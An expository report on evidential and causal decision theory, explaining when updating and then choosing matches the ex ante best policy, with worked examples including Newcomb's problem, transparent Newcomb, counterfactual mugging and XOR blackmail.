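# Why evidential and causal decision theory can reject the choice that the best policy prescribes

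## Choices, policies and the conditions under which the best of each agree

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, should choose when it is unsure what each of its options will lead to. On the standard account, the agent should maximise expected utility. It gives every possible outcome a number for how much it wants that outcome, weights the number by the outcome's probability, and takes the option with the highest total. The account allows the options to be either single actions, each rated when the occasion for it arises, or policies, which are rules set in advance for what to do in every situation the agent might meet.

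The best choice after an observation is usually the one that the best policy, chosen in advance, prescribes. A doctor who reads each test result and then picks the best treatment will treat her patients as she would under the best protocol she could have written before any results came in. But philosophers have found problems in which the two methods give different answers. In the oldest, Newcomb's problem, a predictor has already set the stakes by forecasting what the agent will do. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that in this problem causal decision theory (CDT) rejects the choice prescribed by the policy that is best *ex ante*, meaning best by the probabilities the agent held before it observed anything. CDT's main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), agrees with the best policy in Newcomb's problem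 but rejects its choice in some others.

The best choice is normally the one that the best policy prescribes. A small theorem guarantees this agreement when its premises hold, but they can fail.

### Observations, policies and what a policy is worth

Someone about to leave home hears a weather forecast and has to decide whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.3. The forecast is right 80% of the time, on wet days and dry days alike. Carrying the umbrella gives a utility of 6 whatever the weather. Going without gives 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one.

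An *observation* is everything the agent knows at the moment of choosing, including its memories. Only two observations matter here, a forecast of rain and a forecast of dry weather, because everything else the person knows is the same in both cases. A *decision point* is an observation together with the actions available to the agent there. A *policy*, written π, assigns an action to every possible observation, and π(o) is the action it assigns to observation o. With two observations and two actions at each, there are four policies.

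The *prior* is the agent's probabilities before any observation. *Updating* on an observation o, or conditioning on it, means replacing the prior probability P(x) of each proposition x with P(x | o) = P(x and o) / P(o). The *value* of a policy π, written V(π), is the expected utility of the whole problem, calculated with the prior, when the agent follows π. A *best policy* is one with the highest V(π). Cooper and colleagues call this the "ex ante optimal policy".

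The blog post *SUDT*, which sets out a deliberately simple model for choosing policies, has a fuller list of ingredients: possible worlds w with a prior over them, the situations in which the agent might have to decide (each covering both sensory input and memories), the actions available in each situation, and a function from a world and a policy to an outcome. In that notation

V(π) = Σ_w P(w) · u(w, π).

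The utility depends on the entire policy, including what the agent would have done had it observed something else. In the umbrella example, this dependence makes no difference, because nothing in the world responds to what the person would have done after the other forecast. One reader of the post objected that such a model seems to settle every coin flip before the agent acts, though a coin might be tossed only because of something the agent did. The reader suggested a single-player game tree instead, and we will need such trees below for agents that act more than once.

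The four policies have these values:

| Policy | After a forecast of rain | After a forecast of dry weather | V(π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecast | umbrella | no umbrella | 7.88 |
| Never carry | no umbrella | no umbrella | 7 |
| Always carry | umbrella | umbrella | 6 |
| Defy the forecast | no umbrella | umbrella | 5.12 |

For the first figure, rain with a correct forecast has probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and dry weather with a mistaken forecast of rain has probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The forecast is therefore for rain with probability 0.38, in which case the person takes the umbrella and gets 6. With probability 0.56 the forecast is correctly for dry weather, and the person gets 10. With the remaining probability of 0.06, the person gets wet and gets nothing. The sum is 0.38 × 6 + 0.56 × 10 = 7.88. Defying the forecast means carrying an umbrella with probability 0.62, which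 contributes 3.72, and staying dry without one with probability 0.14, which adds 1.4.

Someone who never thinks about policies would still end up following the forecast. A forecast of rain raises their probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. Going without an umbrella is then worth about 3.7, which is less than the 6 from taking one, so they take it. A forecast of dry weather lowers the probability of rain to 0.06/0.62, or just under 0.1. Going without is then worth about 9.03, so they leave the umbrella at home. Together, these two decisions make up the policy of following the forecast, and their values, weighted by the probability of each forecast, add up to the policy's value: 0.38 × 6 + 0.62 × 9.03 = 7.88.

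### Two formulas for the worth of an action

"The expected utility of an action, given what the agent has observed" can mean two things. In the notation that MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use (slightly simplified), an agent that follows EDT picks the action a with the highest value of

E[u | A = a, O = o],

and an agent that follows CDT picks the one with the highest value of

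E[u | do(A = a), O = o].

Here A is the action, O the observation and E an expectation. The EDT formula treats the action as evidence, just like the observation, and gives how good a world the agent should expect to be in if it learns that it does a. The *do* in the CDT formula comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. To evaluate it, the agent takes a graph of what causes what, removes every arrow that leads into the action, sets the action to a, and recalculates the probabilities of whatever the action affects, leaving all others unchanged.

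*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the difference between the two suppositions with a choice between banknotes. A sensible agent is offered a $1 note and a $100 note and may keep only one. Anyone who learned that she had taken the $1 would suspect that she knew of a reason to, such as a stranger nearby buying $1 notes for $1,000 each. But if we suppose that she takes the $1 and the rest of the world stays as it is, she ends up poorer than if she had taken the $100. An agent that follows EDT need not conclude that taking the $1 is better, because it conditions on what it sees as well as on what it does, and it may be able to see that nobody is buying.

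The difference between the theories can be reduced to a single factor. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the environment a hidden state s, which holds the facts that the agent cannot see. Under either theory, the agent works out how well action a would do in each hidden state and takes a weighted average. The weight on s is P(s | o, a) in EDT and P(s | o) in CDT. An agent that follows EDT therefore treats the action it is considering as evidence about hidden facts, while an agent that follows CDT does not, because its action has no influence over them. In the paper's example, looking at cat pictures can be a way to procrastinate and also evidence that the air in the room is bad. The paper also has to require that the agent's model give every action a positive probability. If the agent were certain it would not do a, it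 could not condition on doing a, and the action's value under EDT would be undefined.

The formulas for evidential and causal decision theory both include the term O = o, which stands for the agent's observation. Both kinds of agent update their probabilities on what they observe before comparing actions, which makes the two theories *updateful*. An *updateless* theory leaves out O = o and rates policies, or the actions they contain, by the prior. MacDermott and colleagues think the important change is dropping the observation rather than moving from actions to policies, because an agent that rated whole policies but still conditioned on its observation would, in nearly any reasonable problem, do the same as one that rated actions.

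### Separated and embedded agents

In the standard textbook picture of AI, an agent sends actions into an environment, the environment sends back observations, and nothing else passes between them. Everitt and colleagues call this picture dualistic and think it accurate for a program that plays chess or go. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates it with Alexei, a *separated* agent who is playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pixels, Alexei sits outside it, and he never has to think about himself to play well. The paper contrasts him with Emmy, an *embedded* agent who lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same material as the rest of that world and is smaller than it, and it may contain copies of her or things that predict her reliably.

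For a separated agent, whoever sets up the problem can specify the probabilities of the results that follow each action. The statistician Leonard Savage's version of decision theory starts from these probabilities, and once they are given, EDT and CDT agree. For an embedded agent, it is not obvious what the probabilities should be. Everitt and colleagues treat the two theories as rival ways of specifying them, with EDT using conditional probabilities and CDT using causal ones.

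*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction in terms of belief. A "decoupled" agent has beliefs about an environment that excludes the agent itself, while an embedded agent has beliefs about a universe that includes its own policy, so what it learns about its own conduct can inform what it expects of others. This is a realistic possibility for AI systems, because several may be instances of one base model, and two that have never been in contact may have arrived at much the same solution to the same task.

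The best choice and the best policy can still agree when the agent is embedded in its environment. The person with the umbrella is as much a part of the physical world as Emmy is, but that person's disposition to act in a certain way on hearing a forecast does not affect the clouds, so in this problem the person might as well be Alexei. The agreement depends on whether the policy affects anything relevant other than through the actions it produces.

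### The agreement result

Suppose, to begin with, that the agent chooses only once. Updating and then choosing is sure to carry out a best policy under three conditions:

1. *Fixed chances*: the chance of each observation does not depend on the policy.
2. *Local payoffs*: the payoff after an observation depends only on the action taken there and on facts whose probabilities do not vary with the policy.
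3. *No repeats*: the agent meets each observation at most once.

The proof begins by sorting all the ways the problem could go according to what the agent observes. (If in some of them the agent never gets to choose, that can count as one more observation, with a single action available.) The expected utility of following π is then the average of the expected utilities after each observation, weighted by how likely the observation is:

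V(π) = Σ_o P(o | π) · E[u | o, π].

By the condition of fixed chances, P(o | π) is the same number for every policy, so it can be written P(o). By the condition of local payoffs, once o has occurred the only part of the policy that still makes a difference is its entry for o, so E[u | o, π] is equal to E[u | o, π(o)]. Hence

V(π) = Σ_o P(o) · E[u | o, π(o)].

Each term of this sum contains one entry of the policy, and no two terms share an entry. Since a policy can combine any action at one observation with any action at another, maximizing each term separately maximizes the sum. This means choosing, for each o, the action a with the highest E[u | o, a]. The factor P(o) doesn't affect which action that is, as long as it is positive. An agent that observes o, updates, and then takes the action that looks best makes the same choice.

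In the umbrella problem the two terms are 0.38 × 6 and 0.62 × 9.03. Swapping the action after a forecast of rain changes only the first term, from 2.28 to 1.4, and swapping the action after a dry forecast changes only the second, from 5.6 to 3.72. The four values in the table are the four possible sums of a first term and a second term.

The no-repeats condition, whose role is less obvious, guarantees that the agent's present action is the same as the action its policy assigns to o. If o could come up twice in one run, changing π(o) would change two actions, while an agent deliberating on one occasion might reasonably think it was choosing only one of them. The standard case is the absent-minded driver, who cannot tell the first motorway exit from the second. The other two conditions fail in more familiar ways, for example when a predictor works out the agent's policy and uses it to decide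 what the agent will see or what it will be paid.

The conditions are sufficient for agreement but not necessary. Newcomb's problem violates local payoffs, because the money in the box depends on the policy the predictor foresaw, yet EDT still picks the best policy's action. The theorem also does not determine what to do at an observation with zero probability. That observation's term in the sum is zero whatever the policy prescribes, so a best policy can prescribe any action there.

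The proof assumes that agents maximise expected utility. It needs the value of a policy to be a sum with one term for each observation, and other rules for choosing under uncertainty need not have this property. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, studied a very broad class of such rules, including some that use no probabilities. They treat it as long established that choosing a whole plan and choosing step by step are equivalent for agents that maximise expected utility, and they cite earlier work showing that this equivalence breaks down without expected utility. An agent may therefore depart from its best plan because of an unusual attitude to risk, even when no predictor or copy is involved.

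### Agents that act more than once

Most agents act repeatedly, and their earlier actions affect what they later observe, so the condition of fixed chances, read literally, fails for them. In an example from Huntley and Troffaes, someone planning a walk in the Lake District can buy a newspaper with the weather forecast before deciding whether to pack a waterproof. Whether the walker sees a forecast depends on the earlier decision to buy the newspaper.

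The umbrella problem can have the same structure. Suppose getting the forecast now lowers utility by 0.5, and the person first decides whether to get it. There are four decision points: the initial one, the one for a person who declined the forecast, and one after each possible forecast. That makes sixteen policies. They have only six different values, which are 7.38, 7, 6.5, 6, 5.5 and 4.62, and the best policy is to get the forecast and follow it.

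We can reach the same answer by starting with the last decisions. After subtracting the price of the forecast, the best action is worth 5.5 if the forecast is rain (taking the umbrella) and about 8.53 if it is dry (going without). For someone who did not pay, going without is best and is worth 7. Paying is therefore worth 0.38 × 5.5 + 0.62 × 8.53 = 7.38, compared with 7 for not paying. In this procedure, called *backward induction*, we solve the last decisions first, replace each with the value of its best action, and repeat for the decisions that are now last.

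It works in general if the agent has perfect memory and if the world responds to its actions alone. Write h for a history, the full record of the agent's observations and actions up to now. In place of fixed chances one needs the weaker assumption that the chance of the next observation depends on h and on the action the agent takes at h, and on no other feature of its policy. The probability of arriving at h is then a product of such chances along the way. It depends on the actions that the policy prescribes earlier on the path to h. It does not depend on what the policy prescribes at h, or on any branch that leads elsewhere. For the final decisions everything is therefore as it was in the one-shot proof, with weights that the final actions cannot alter and one entry of the policy in each term. Replacing those decisions by their best values moves the argument one step back, and the value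 of any history comes out as

W(h) = max_a Σ_o P(o | h, a) · W(h, a, o),

where (h, a, o) is the history h extended by the action a and the next observation o, and where W at the end of the problem is just the utility of the outcome. Everitt and colleagues build the sequential forms of EDT and CDT on a recursion of this kind, in which the agent also collects utility along the way. They call a policy optimal and time consistent if it prescribes the best action at every history by the values so computed.

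When an agent has perfect memory, each observation contains all the earlier ones, so no observation can repeat and the condition of no repeats is always met. Each observation also belongs to exactly one history. If the agent forgets, two histories may lead to the same observation, and its policy then has only one entry for both. The best action for one history may be a poor one for the other, but the agent can't choose separately for each.

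The sixteen policies also show in what sense choice and policy agree. Two of them tie at 7.38. They differ only in what they prescribe for a person who has declined to pay, and one of them has that person carry an umbrella, which is worth 6, when going without is worth 7. An agent that updates and then chooses would refuse to carry it. This refusal doesn't change the policy's value, because someone following either policy always pays and so never reaches that decision point. Taking the best available action at every decision point therefore gives a best policy. A best policy, in turn, prescribes a best available action at every decision point that someone following it might reach, but what it prescribes elsewhere doesn't affect V(π).

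Huntley and Troffaes require a slightly stronger property, *subtree perfectness*, which holds when what is optimal in a later part of a problem does not depend on the larger problem around it. For example, someone who plans to turn down scones now and choose ice cream over cake afterwards should still choose ice cream when that is the only choice they face. Huntley and Troffaes prove their results assuming *act-state independence*, which means that an agent's assessment of the uncertain facts does not shift with its own decision. They treat cases without it as beyond the scope of their work. In Newcomb's problem, the assessment of an agent that follows EDT does shift with its decision, so the classical result does not cover problems of that sort.

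Accounts of updateless decision theory (UDT), the computer scientist Wei Dai's proposal for choosing by the prior, differ slightly on when the best choice and the best policy agree. The explainer *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* limits simply updating and then choosing to problems with one player who has one opportunity to act. A short post, *UDT as a Nash equilibrium*, describes ordinary expected utility maximisation as UDT restricted to single-player games with perfect recall, which allows any number of acts. Backward induction accounts for the difference.

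The sequential case also requires that the agent want the same things throughout. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent with a sliding horizon, which at each step cares about a fixed number of steps ahead, will make plans and then abandon them, because at every step it begins to care about a part of the future it previously ignored. An agent that cares about its total utility up to one fixed date does not have this problem. The agent with the sliding horizon also fails to carry out its own best plan, but the cause is the change in its utility function rather than its use of EDT or CDT.

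### When EDT and CDT coincide

The quantity E[u | o, a] in the proof looks like the EDT formula, and an agent that follows CDT uses a different one. Under the conditions of fixed chances and local payoffs the two are equal. Let s stand for the facts, other than the action, on which the payoff depends. By assumption the probabilities of s and of o are the same under every policy, so P(s | o, π) is equal to P(s | o) whatever π may be. An agent that has observed o and learns that it does a thereby learns that its policy is one of those with π(o) = a. Every policy in that group leaves the probability of s where it was. It follows that

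P(s | o, a) = P(s | o),

and these are the very weights that separated EDT from CDT. Someone who has heard the forecast learns nothing further about the weather from noticing that they have picked up an umbrella.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, EDT and CDT prescribe the same action whenever the action causes every correlation between it and anything else. The causal condition matters because actions correlate with many things, and most of these correlations are harmless. In Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a student wonders whether to study for an exam. She reasons that she will either pass or fail, that either way she would have had more fun by not studying, and that she should therefore not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as fixed when it depends on what she does. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not.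 With Schwarz's utilities, studying has an expected utility of 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. CDT gives the same figures, because studying causes the higher chance of passing and the *do* operator leaves that link intact. In the theorem's terms, passing is part of the action's payoff rather than part of s.

"Does not depend on the policy" can mean either probabilistic or causal independence, which Schwarz distinguishes. The argument above used the probabilistic sense, in which the agent's probability for s is the same conditional on every policy. A gene that makes people more likely both to smoke and to fall ill is causally independent of the policy, since nobody's policy alters their genes. Yet smoking would still be evidence of the gene, so P(s | o, a) could differ from P(s | o). On the causal reading, with V(π) also computed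 by intervening on the policy, the agreement result holds for CDT but not in general for EDT. On the probabilistic reading it holds for both, and this report uses the three conditions in that sense from here on.

Both senses are satisfied when the policy affects the world only through the acts it produces and nothing else influences both the policy and the world. A second copy of the agent's program running elsewhere is enough to break this condition. The copy's behaviour is correlated with the agent's action but not caused by it, so it matters which of the two formulas the agent uses.

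## Four problems in which EDT or CDT rejects the best policy's choice

A predictor can take the place of the copy. If someone predicts what an agent will do and arranges her situation accordingly, that situation depends on her policy even though her present act does not cause it. Philosophers and AI researchers have built many decision problems around such predictors. In Newcomb's problem, CDT rejects the best policy's choice; in XOR blackmail, EDT does; and in transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging, both do. Sums of money stand for utilities in all four, so the agent values $2,000 exactly twice as much as $1,000.

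### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would one-box, and left the box empty otherwise. The predictor is correct for 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, and the agent knows all this.

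The problem is named after the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, quotes a version without boxes by James Joyce, in which a psychologist who knows you well stops you on a Monday and offers you a $1,000 note. The previous Friday he paid $1,000,000 into your bank account if he expected you to refuse the note, and nothing if he expected you to accept. Greene likes this version because it makes it very clear that refusing the note will not put money in the account.

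The agent has a real choice at only one observation, so a policy here comes to the same thing as an action. The two policies are worth

V(one-box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two-box) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

An agent that follows EDT arrives at the same figures. The opaque box is full with probability 0.99 given that she one-boxes and 0.01 given that she two-boxes, so she one-boxes. With these sums, one-boxing has the higher value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

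An agent that follows CDT treats the contents of the box as fixed, since nothing she does now can change them. Let p be her probability that the box is full. She then values one-boxing at p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing at p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so she takes both boxes. If she knows that she reasons this way, she should set p at 0.01. She then values two-boxing at $11,000, which is the policy's actual value. But she values one-boxing at $10,000, which is $980,000 less than one-boxers collect on average.

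The local payoffs condition fails here because the opaque box is full with probability 0.99 under one policy and 0.01 under the other. The chance of each observation stays the same, because she sees the same two boxes whichever policy she follows. EDT still agrees with the best policy, because conditioning on her action gives the same information about the box as conditioning on her policy would.

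CDT's rejection of one-boxing does not depend on updating. The agent learns nothing about the opaque box's contents by standing in front of the boxes. If she left the term O = o out of the CDT formula, she would still hold the contents fixed and take both boxes. The rejection does depend on when she chooses. *Functional Decision Theory* describes a CDT agent who can bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor makes the forecast. She would do so, because committing at that stage would cause a favourable forecast. CDT thus ranks the two policies in the same order as V(π) until the forecast is made, after which it recommends two-boxing.

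Greene explains the disagreement by comparing two experiments. In the first, the experimenter varies the act and controls for everything the act does not cause, including the contents of the box. She finds that taking both boxes leaves people $1,000 richer than they would otherwise have been. In the second, she varies the decision theory her subjects follow and lets the predictor respond to each of them. Subjects whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to get $1 million, and the others tend to get $1,000. The CDT formula describes the first experiment, while V(π) is the average result for each group in the second.

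Not every form of EDT recommends one-boxing. Some philosophers have added a stage of self-examination, such as Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", which holds that an agent who already knows her own inclinations learns nothing more about the hidden facts from acting on them. *Functional Decision Theory* acknowledges that EDT can recommend two-boxing with that addition, or with a related one by Richard Jeffrey called ratification. The plain formula recommends one-boxing unless the agent is already certain that she will take both boxes.

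A prisoner's dilemma between copies has the same structure, as David Lewis argued in 1979. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes two identical deterministic programs that must each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The programs always make the same choice, so a policy of cooperating is worth 2 and a policy of defecting is worth 1. A program that follows CDT treats the probability p that its twin cooperates as fixed, whatever it does itself. It therefore values cooperation at 2p and defection at 2p + 1, and defects.

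The same problem can arise without an exact copy. Soares and Fallenstein also imagine an AI system in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. If the programmers cooperate exactly when they expect cooperation, then with the same payoffs the AI's expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 for defecting, but CDT still recommends defecting.

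### Transparent Newcomb

Now let both boxes be transparent, so that the agent sees whether the large one is full before she chooses. Her choice may depend on what she sees, so the problem has to specify which case the predictor forecasts. In the variant that *Functional Decision Theory* analyses, the predictor fills the large box if and only if it forecasts that she would leave the small box on seeing both full. What she would do on seeing the large box empty doesn't affect the predictor's decision.

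Yudkowsky and Soares credit this variant to Gary Drescher, who published it in 2006. Greene traces the general idea to a paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, first published in 1978. In their version, the subject takes the contents of the opaque box, learns what they are, and only then decides whether to take the $1,000 as well.

There are now two observations and four policies. At 99% accuracy they have these values:

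| On seeing the large box full | On seeing it empty | V(π) |
|---|---|---|
| leave the small box | take the small box | $990,010 |
| leave the small box | leave the small box | $990,000 |
| take both | take the small box | $11,000 |
| take both | leave the small box | $10,010 |

The best policy gets the million with probability 0.99. With probability 0.01 the predictor errs and the agent gets only the $1,000, which adds $10 to the average. If she would instead take both boxes when she sees that they are full, she gets $1,001,000 with probability 0.01 and, provided she also takes the small box when the large one is empty, $1,000 with probability 0.99.

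Suppose she sees that the large box is full. She gets $1,001,000 if she takes both boxes and $1,000,000 if she leaves the small one. EDT and CDT assign the same values to these options, because she can already see everything that affects her payoff. Both theories therefore recommend taking both boxes and reject the best policy's choice, which is to leave the small one. If she sees that the large box is empty, EDT, CDT and the best policy all prescribe taking the $1,000.

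Local payoffs holds in this problem. Once the agent has seen what is in the large box, her payoff depends on nothing but what she takes. Fixed chances fails, because the probability of seeing a full box is 0.99 under some policies and 0.01 under others. In the sum from the agreement result,

V(π) = P(full | π) · E[u | full, π(full)] + P(empty | π) · E[u | empty, π(empty)],

leaving the small box lowers the expected utility after "full" by $1,000 and raises the probability of "full" by 0.98. An agent who has updated on seeing the full box gives that observation a probability of 1 whatever she goes on to do. The only effect of her choice that still enters her calculation is the $1,000.

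People who follow either theory seldom face this decision, because they see the large box full only about once in a hundred times. Otherwise they find it empty and take the $1,000. If the predictor were infallible, they would never see a full box, but what they would have done if they had seen one would still cost them $999,000. In ordinary sequential problems, such as paying for a weather forecast, what a policy prescribes for a situation that never comes up doesn't affect the policy's value. That no longer holds when the prescription helps determine whether the situation comes up.

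Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is the same problem in another setting. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. The agent values her life at $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, neither EDT nor CDT gives her a reason to pay. If she follows either theory and knows it, she can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave her behind.

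*Functional Decision Theory* calls the two problems "precisely equivalent", and their utilities do differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect any choice. Reaching the city and keeping the money has a utility of 0, reaching it and paying has −1,000, and staying in the desert has −1,000,000. Adding 1,001,000 to each gives 1,001,000, 1,000,000 and 1,000. In the boxes problem, these are the utilities of taking both full boxes, taking only the full large one, and finding the large one empty and taking the $1,000. If the driver is as accurate about sincere promises as about lies, the best policy beats keeping the money by $979,010, the same as the gap between $990,010 and $11,000 in the boxes problem.

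### Counterfactual mugging

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits counterfactual mugging to Vladimir Nesov, who described it in 2009, and presents it with small stakes. Omega, which predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether she would have paid after heads, and gives her $100 if so and nothing otherwise. She knows these rules. If she pays after heads, she gets nothing in return, whereas an agent who leaves the small box in transparent Newcomb at least has a million dollars in front of her.

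Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

V(pay) = ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Suppose the coin then lands heads and Omega asks for the money. Paying now costs $10 and brings nothing in return. Under CDT this is because handing over the money has no good effects. Under EDT, paying is evidence that she is someone who would have received $100 after tails, but she has already conditioned on heads, and tails now has a probability of zero. Both theories tell her to refuse. (This assumes she is sure that Omega is really asking her, and that she isn't herself a simulation that Omega is using to make the prediction.)

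The chance of each observation is fixed here, since the coin lands heads half the time for payers and refusers alike. The condition that fails is local payoffs, and it fails at the observation where the agent has nothing to decide. Writing "asked" for the observation after heads and "not asked" for the one after tails, we have

V(π) = ½ · E[u | asked, π(asked)] + ½ · E[u | not asked, π(asked)].

The policy's entry for being asked appears in both terms. In the proof of agreement, each entry had its own term, so an agent could safely ignore every term but the one for her own observation. If she ignores the tails term here, she leaves the $100 out of her calculation.

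This also explains why EDT gives the best policy's answer in Newcomb's problem but not in counterfactual mugging. In Newcomb's problem, the term that depends on the policy is the one for the observation the agent actually makes, so conditioning on her action captures the dependence. In counterfactual mugging, the dependence is in the term for an observation she now knows she did not make, and conditioning on her action cannot restore that term.

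Before the toss, an agent following either theory would want to bind herself to paying. Under EDT, the commitment would be evidence of a $100 payment after tails, and under CDT it would help cause one. Both formulas give $45 for binding herself to pay and $0 for binding herself to refuse. Seeing how the coin has landed reverses the recommendation.

Another common version replaces $10 and $100 with $100 and $10,000. This makes paying worth $4,950 in advance, but the two theories still recommend refusing. Omega can also be fallible. At the smaller stakes, paying is the best policy as long as the prediction is right more than 55% of the time.

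The best policy is more sensitive to the prior. The $45 figure assumes that tails has a probability of one half. If the agent's prior gave heads a probability h, paying would be worth 100(1 − h) − 10h, which is positive only when h is below 10/11, or about 0.91. If she had been certain of heads from the start, refusing would have been both the best policy and the best choice, so there would be no conflict. Whether the best policy is to pay or to refuse therefore depends on which information counts as coming before the problem begins.

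### XOR blackmail

EDT has done at least as well as CDT so far, but Soares and Fallenstein devised a problem, "Evidential Blackmail", in which it does worse. An AI system that trades shares assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for honesty has the system's source code, can predict its behavior perfectly, and learns whether the scandal will happen. The researcher then sends a message asking for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the system would pay, or there is a scandal and the system would not pay. The message explains this procedure but not which case has occurred. A system that would pay loses an average of $100.2 million, while one that would refuse loses an average of $0.6 million.

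*Functional Decision Theory* retells the story with a house that may have termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. The owner receives a letter from an honest and infallible predictor who demands $1,000. The predictor sends this letter if and only if exactly one of two things is true: that the house has termites, or that the owner would pay on receiving the letter. "Exactly one of two" is the logical operation called exclusive or, abbreviated XOR, hence the name XOR blackmail. Suppose the chance of termites is 1%. There are then four possibilities:

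| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Owner would pay | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 |
| Owner would refuse | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing |

The values of the two policies are

V(refuse) = 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,000

V(pay) = 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.99 × (−$1,000) = −$10,990.

The owner has termites 1% of the time under either policy, so a policy of paying only adds a $1,000 loss in the 99% of cases where a payer gets the letter.

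Suppose the letter has come. If the owner follows EDT, she reasons that if she pays, the house has no termites and she loses $1,000, and if she refuses, it has termites and she loses $1,000,000. So she pays. If she follows CDT, she gives termites some probability p, which paying will not change. She values refusing at −$1,000,000 × p and paying at $1,000 less, so she refuses. The best policy is also to refuse, so only EDT rejects its choice here.

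MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange in which Soares answers questions about a later paper, describes the owner's choice in terms of which worlds are possible. An infallible predictor ensures that only one row of the table is consistent with what she would do. She determines which row that is, but not whether the house has termites. Paying the $1,000 only ensures that the letter comes when the house is sound and does not come when it is infested.

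The fixed chances condition fails because the letter comes to 99% of payers and 1% of refusers. Before the post arrives, both groups have the same chance of termites. But among those who get the letter, no payer has termites and every refuser does. After the observation, the facts that affect the payoff therefore vary with the policy, so the local payoffs condition also fails in the sense that the proof requires.

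In XOR blackmail, the correlation that EDT relies on is a selection effect. Whether the house has termites is independent of whether the owner would pay, but both help determine whether a letter comes, so they are correlated among people who get one. This correlation appears only once the owner conditions on the letter, whereas in Newcomb's problem the correlation between the action and the contents of the box exists before the agent observes anything, and it affects the values of the policies. If the owner still used evidential probabilities but evaluated her options from her prior, the expected values would be −$10,990 for paying and −$10,000 for refusing, and she would refuse.

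*Functional Decision Theory* points out that self-knowledge doesn't help her. The tickle defence applies when an inclination links the act to the hidden fact, because an agent who has noticed the inclination learns nothing more about that fact from the act. Here the link is the predictor's rule for sending letters, so paying after receiving the letter still goes with a sound house, however well the owner knows her own inclinations. An owner who follows EDT is safe only if she gives paying a probability of zero, and so cannot evaluate it.

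An owner who follows EDT still pays if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. At 99% accuracy, a payer who gets the letter has about a 0.01% chance of termites, and a refuser who gets it has a 50% chance. Under EDT, paying is therefore worth about −$1,102 and refusing −$500,000. But paying is still the worse policy, by $1,000 times the chance that a payer gets the letter.

The case bears on David Lewis's 1981 complaint that EDT recommends managing the news and "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think that he was right about EDT but that his own example, Newcomb's problem, doesn't show it, because other theories with different principles also recommend one-boxing there. One of these is functional decision theory, which MIRI summarises as choosing the output of one's decision algorithm that has the best effects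 across all instances of the algorithm. Functional decision theory recommends the same choice as EDT in Newcomb's problem but a different one in XOR blackmail, so XOR blackmail is a better example of what Lewis was criticising.

CDT agrees with the best policy here, but partly by accident. An owner who follows CDT ignores how her policy affects which letters she gets. When she imagines paying, she holds the letter and any termites fixed and subtracts $1,000. If she does have termites, she is imagining something that an infallible predictor rules out, since a payer with termites never gets the letter. She still makes the choice that the best policy prescribes, because termites are the only large cost in the calculation and they are independent of what she would do.

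CDT leads an agent to pay some blackmailers. In "mechanical blackmail", another case from *Functional Decision Theory*, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 each to her and to her victim. Once it is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the victim can stop it. She runs it if and only if she predicts that the victim will pay. With the program already running, paying saves $999,000 on either formula, so both theories recommend it, and the blackmailer can predict this. She does not blackmail a victim who would refuse. As in transparent Newcomb, fixed chances fails, though here the best policy makes a bad observation rare instead of making a good one common. If the blackmailer sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer, refusing has an expected cost of $1,000,000 times the rate of such mistakes, so it is the best policy only while that rate is below 0.1%.

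### The verdicts side by side

EDT and CDT each reject the best policy's choice in three of the four problems, but for different reasons. EDT's three rejections all result from updating on the observation. An agent who treated her policy's entry as evidence but kept her prior probabilities would leave the small box, pay Omega and ignore the letter about termites. Keeping the prior probabilities would not correct CDT in the same way, because the forecast would still not be an effect of the act.

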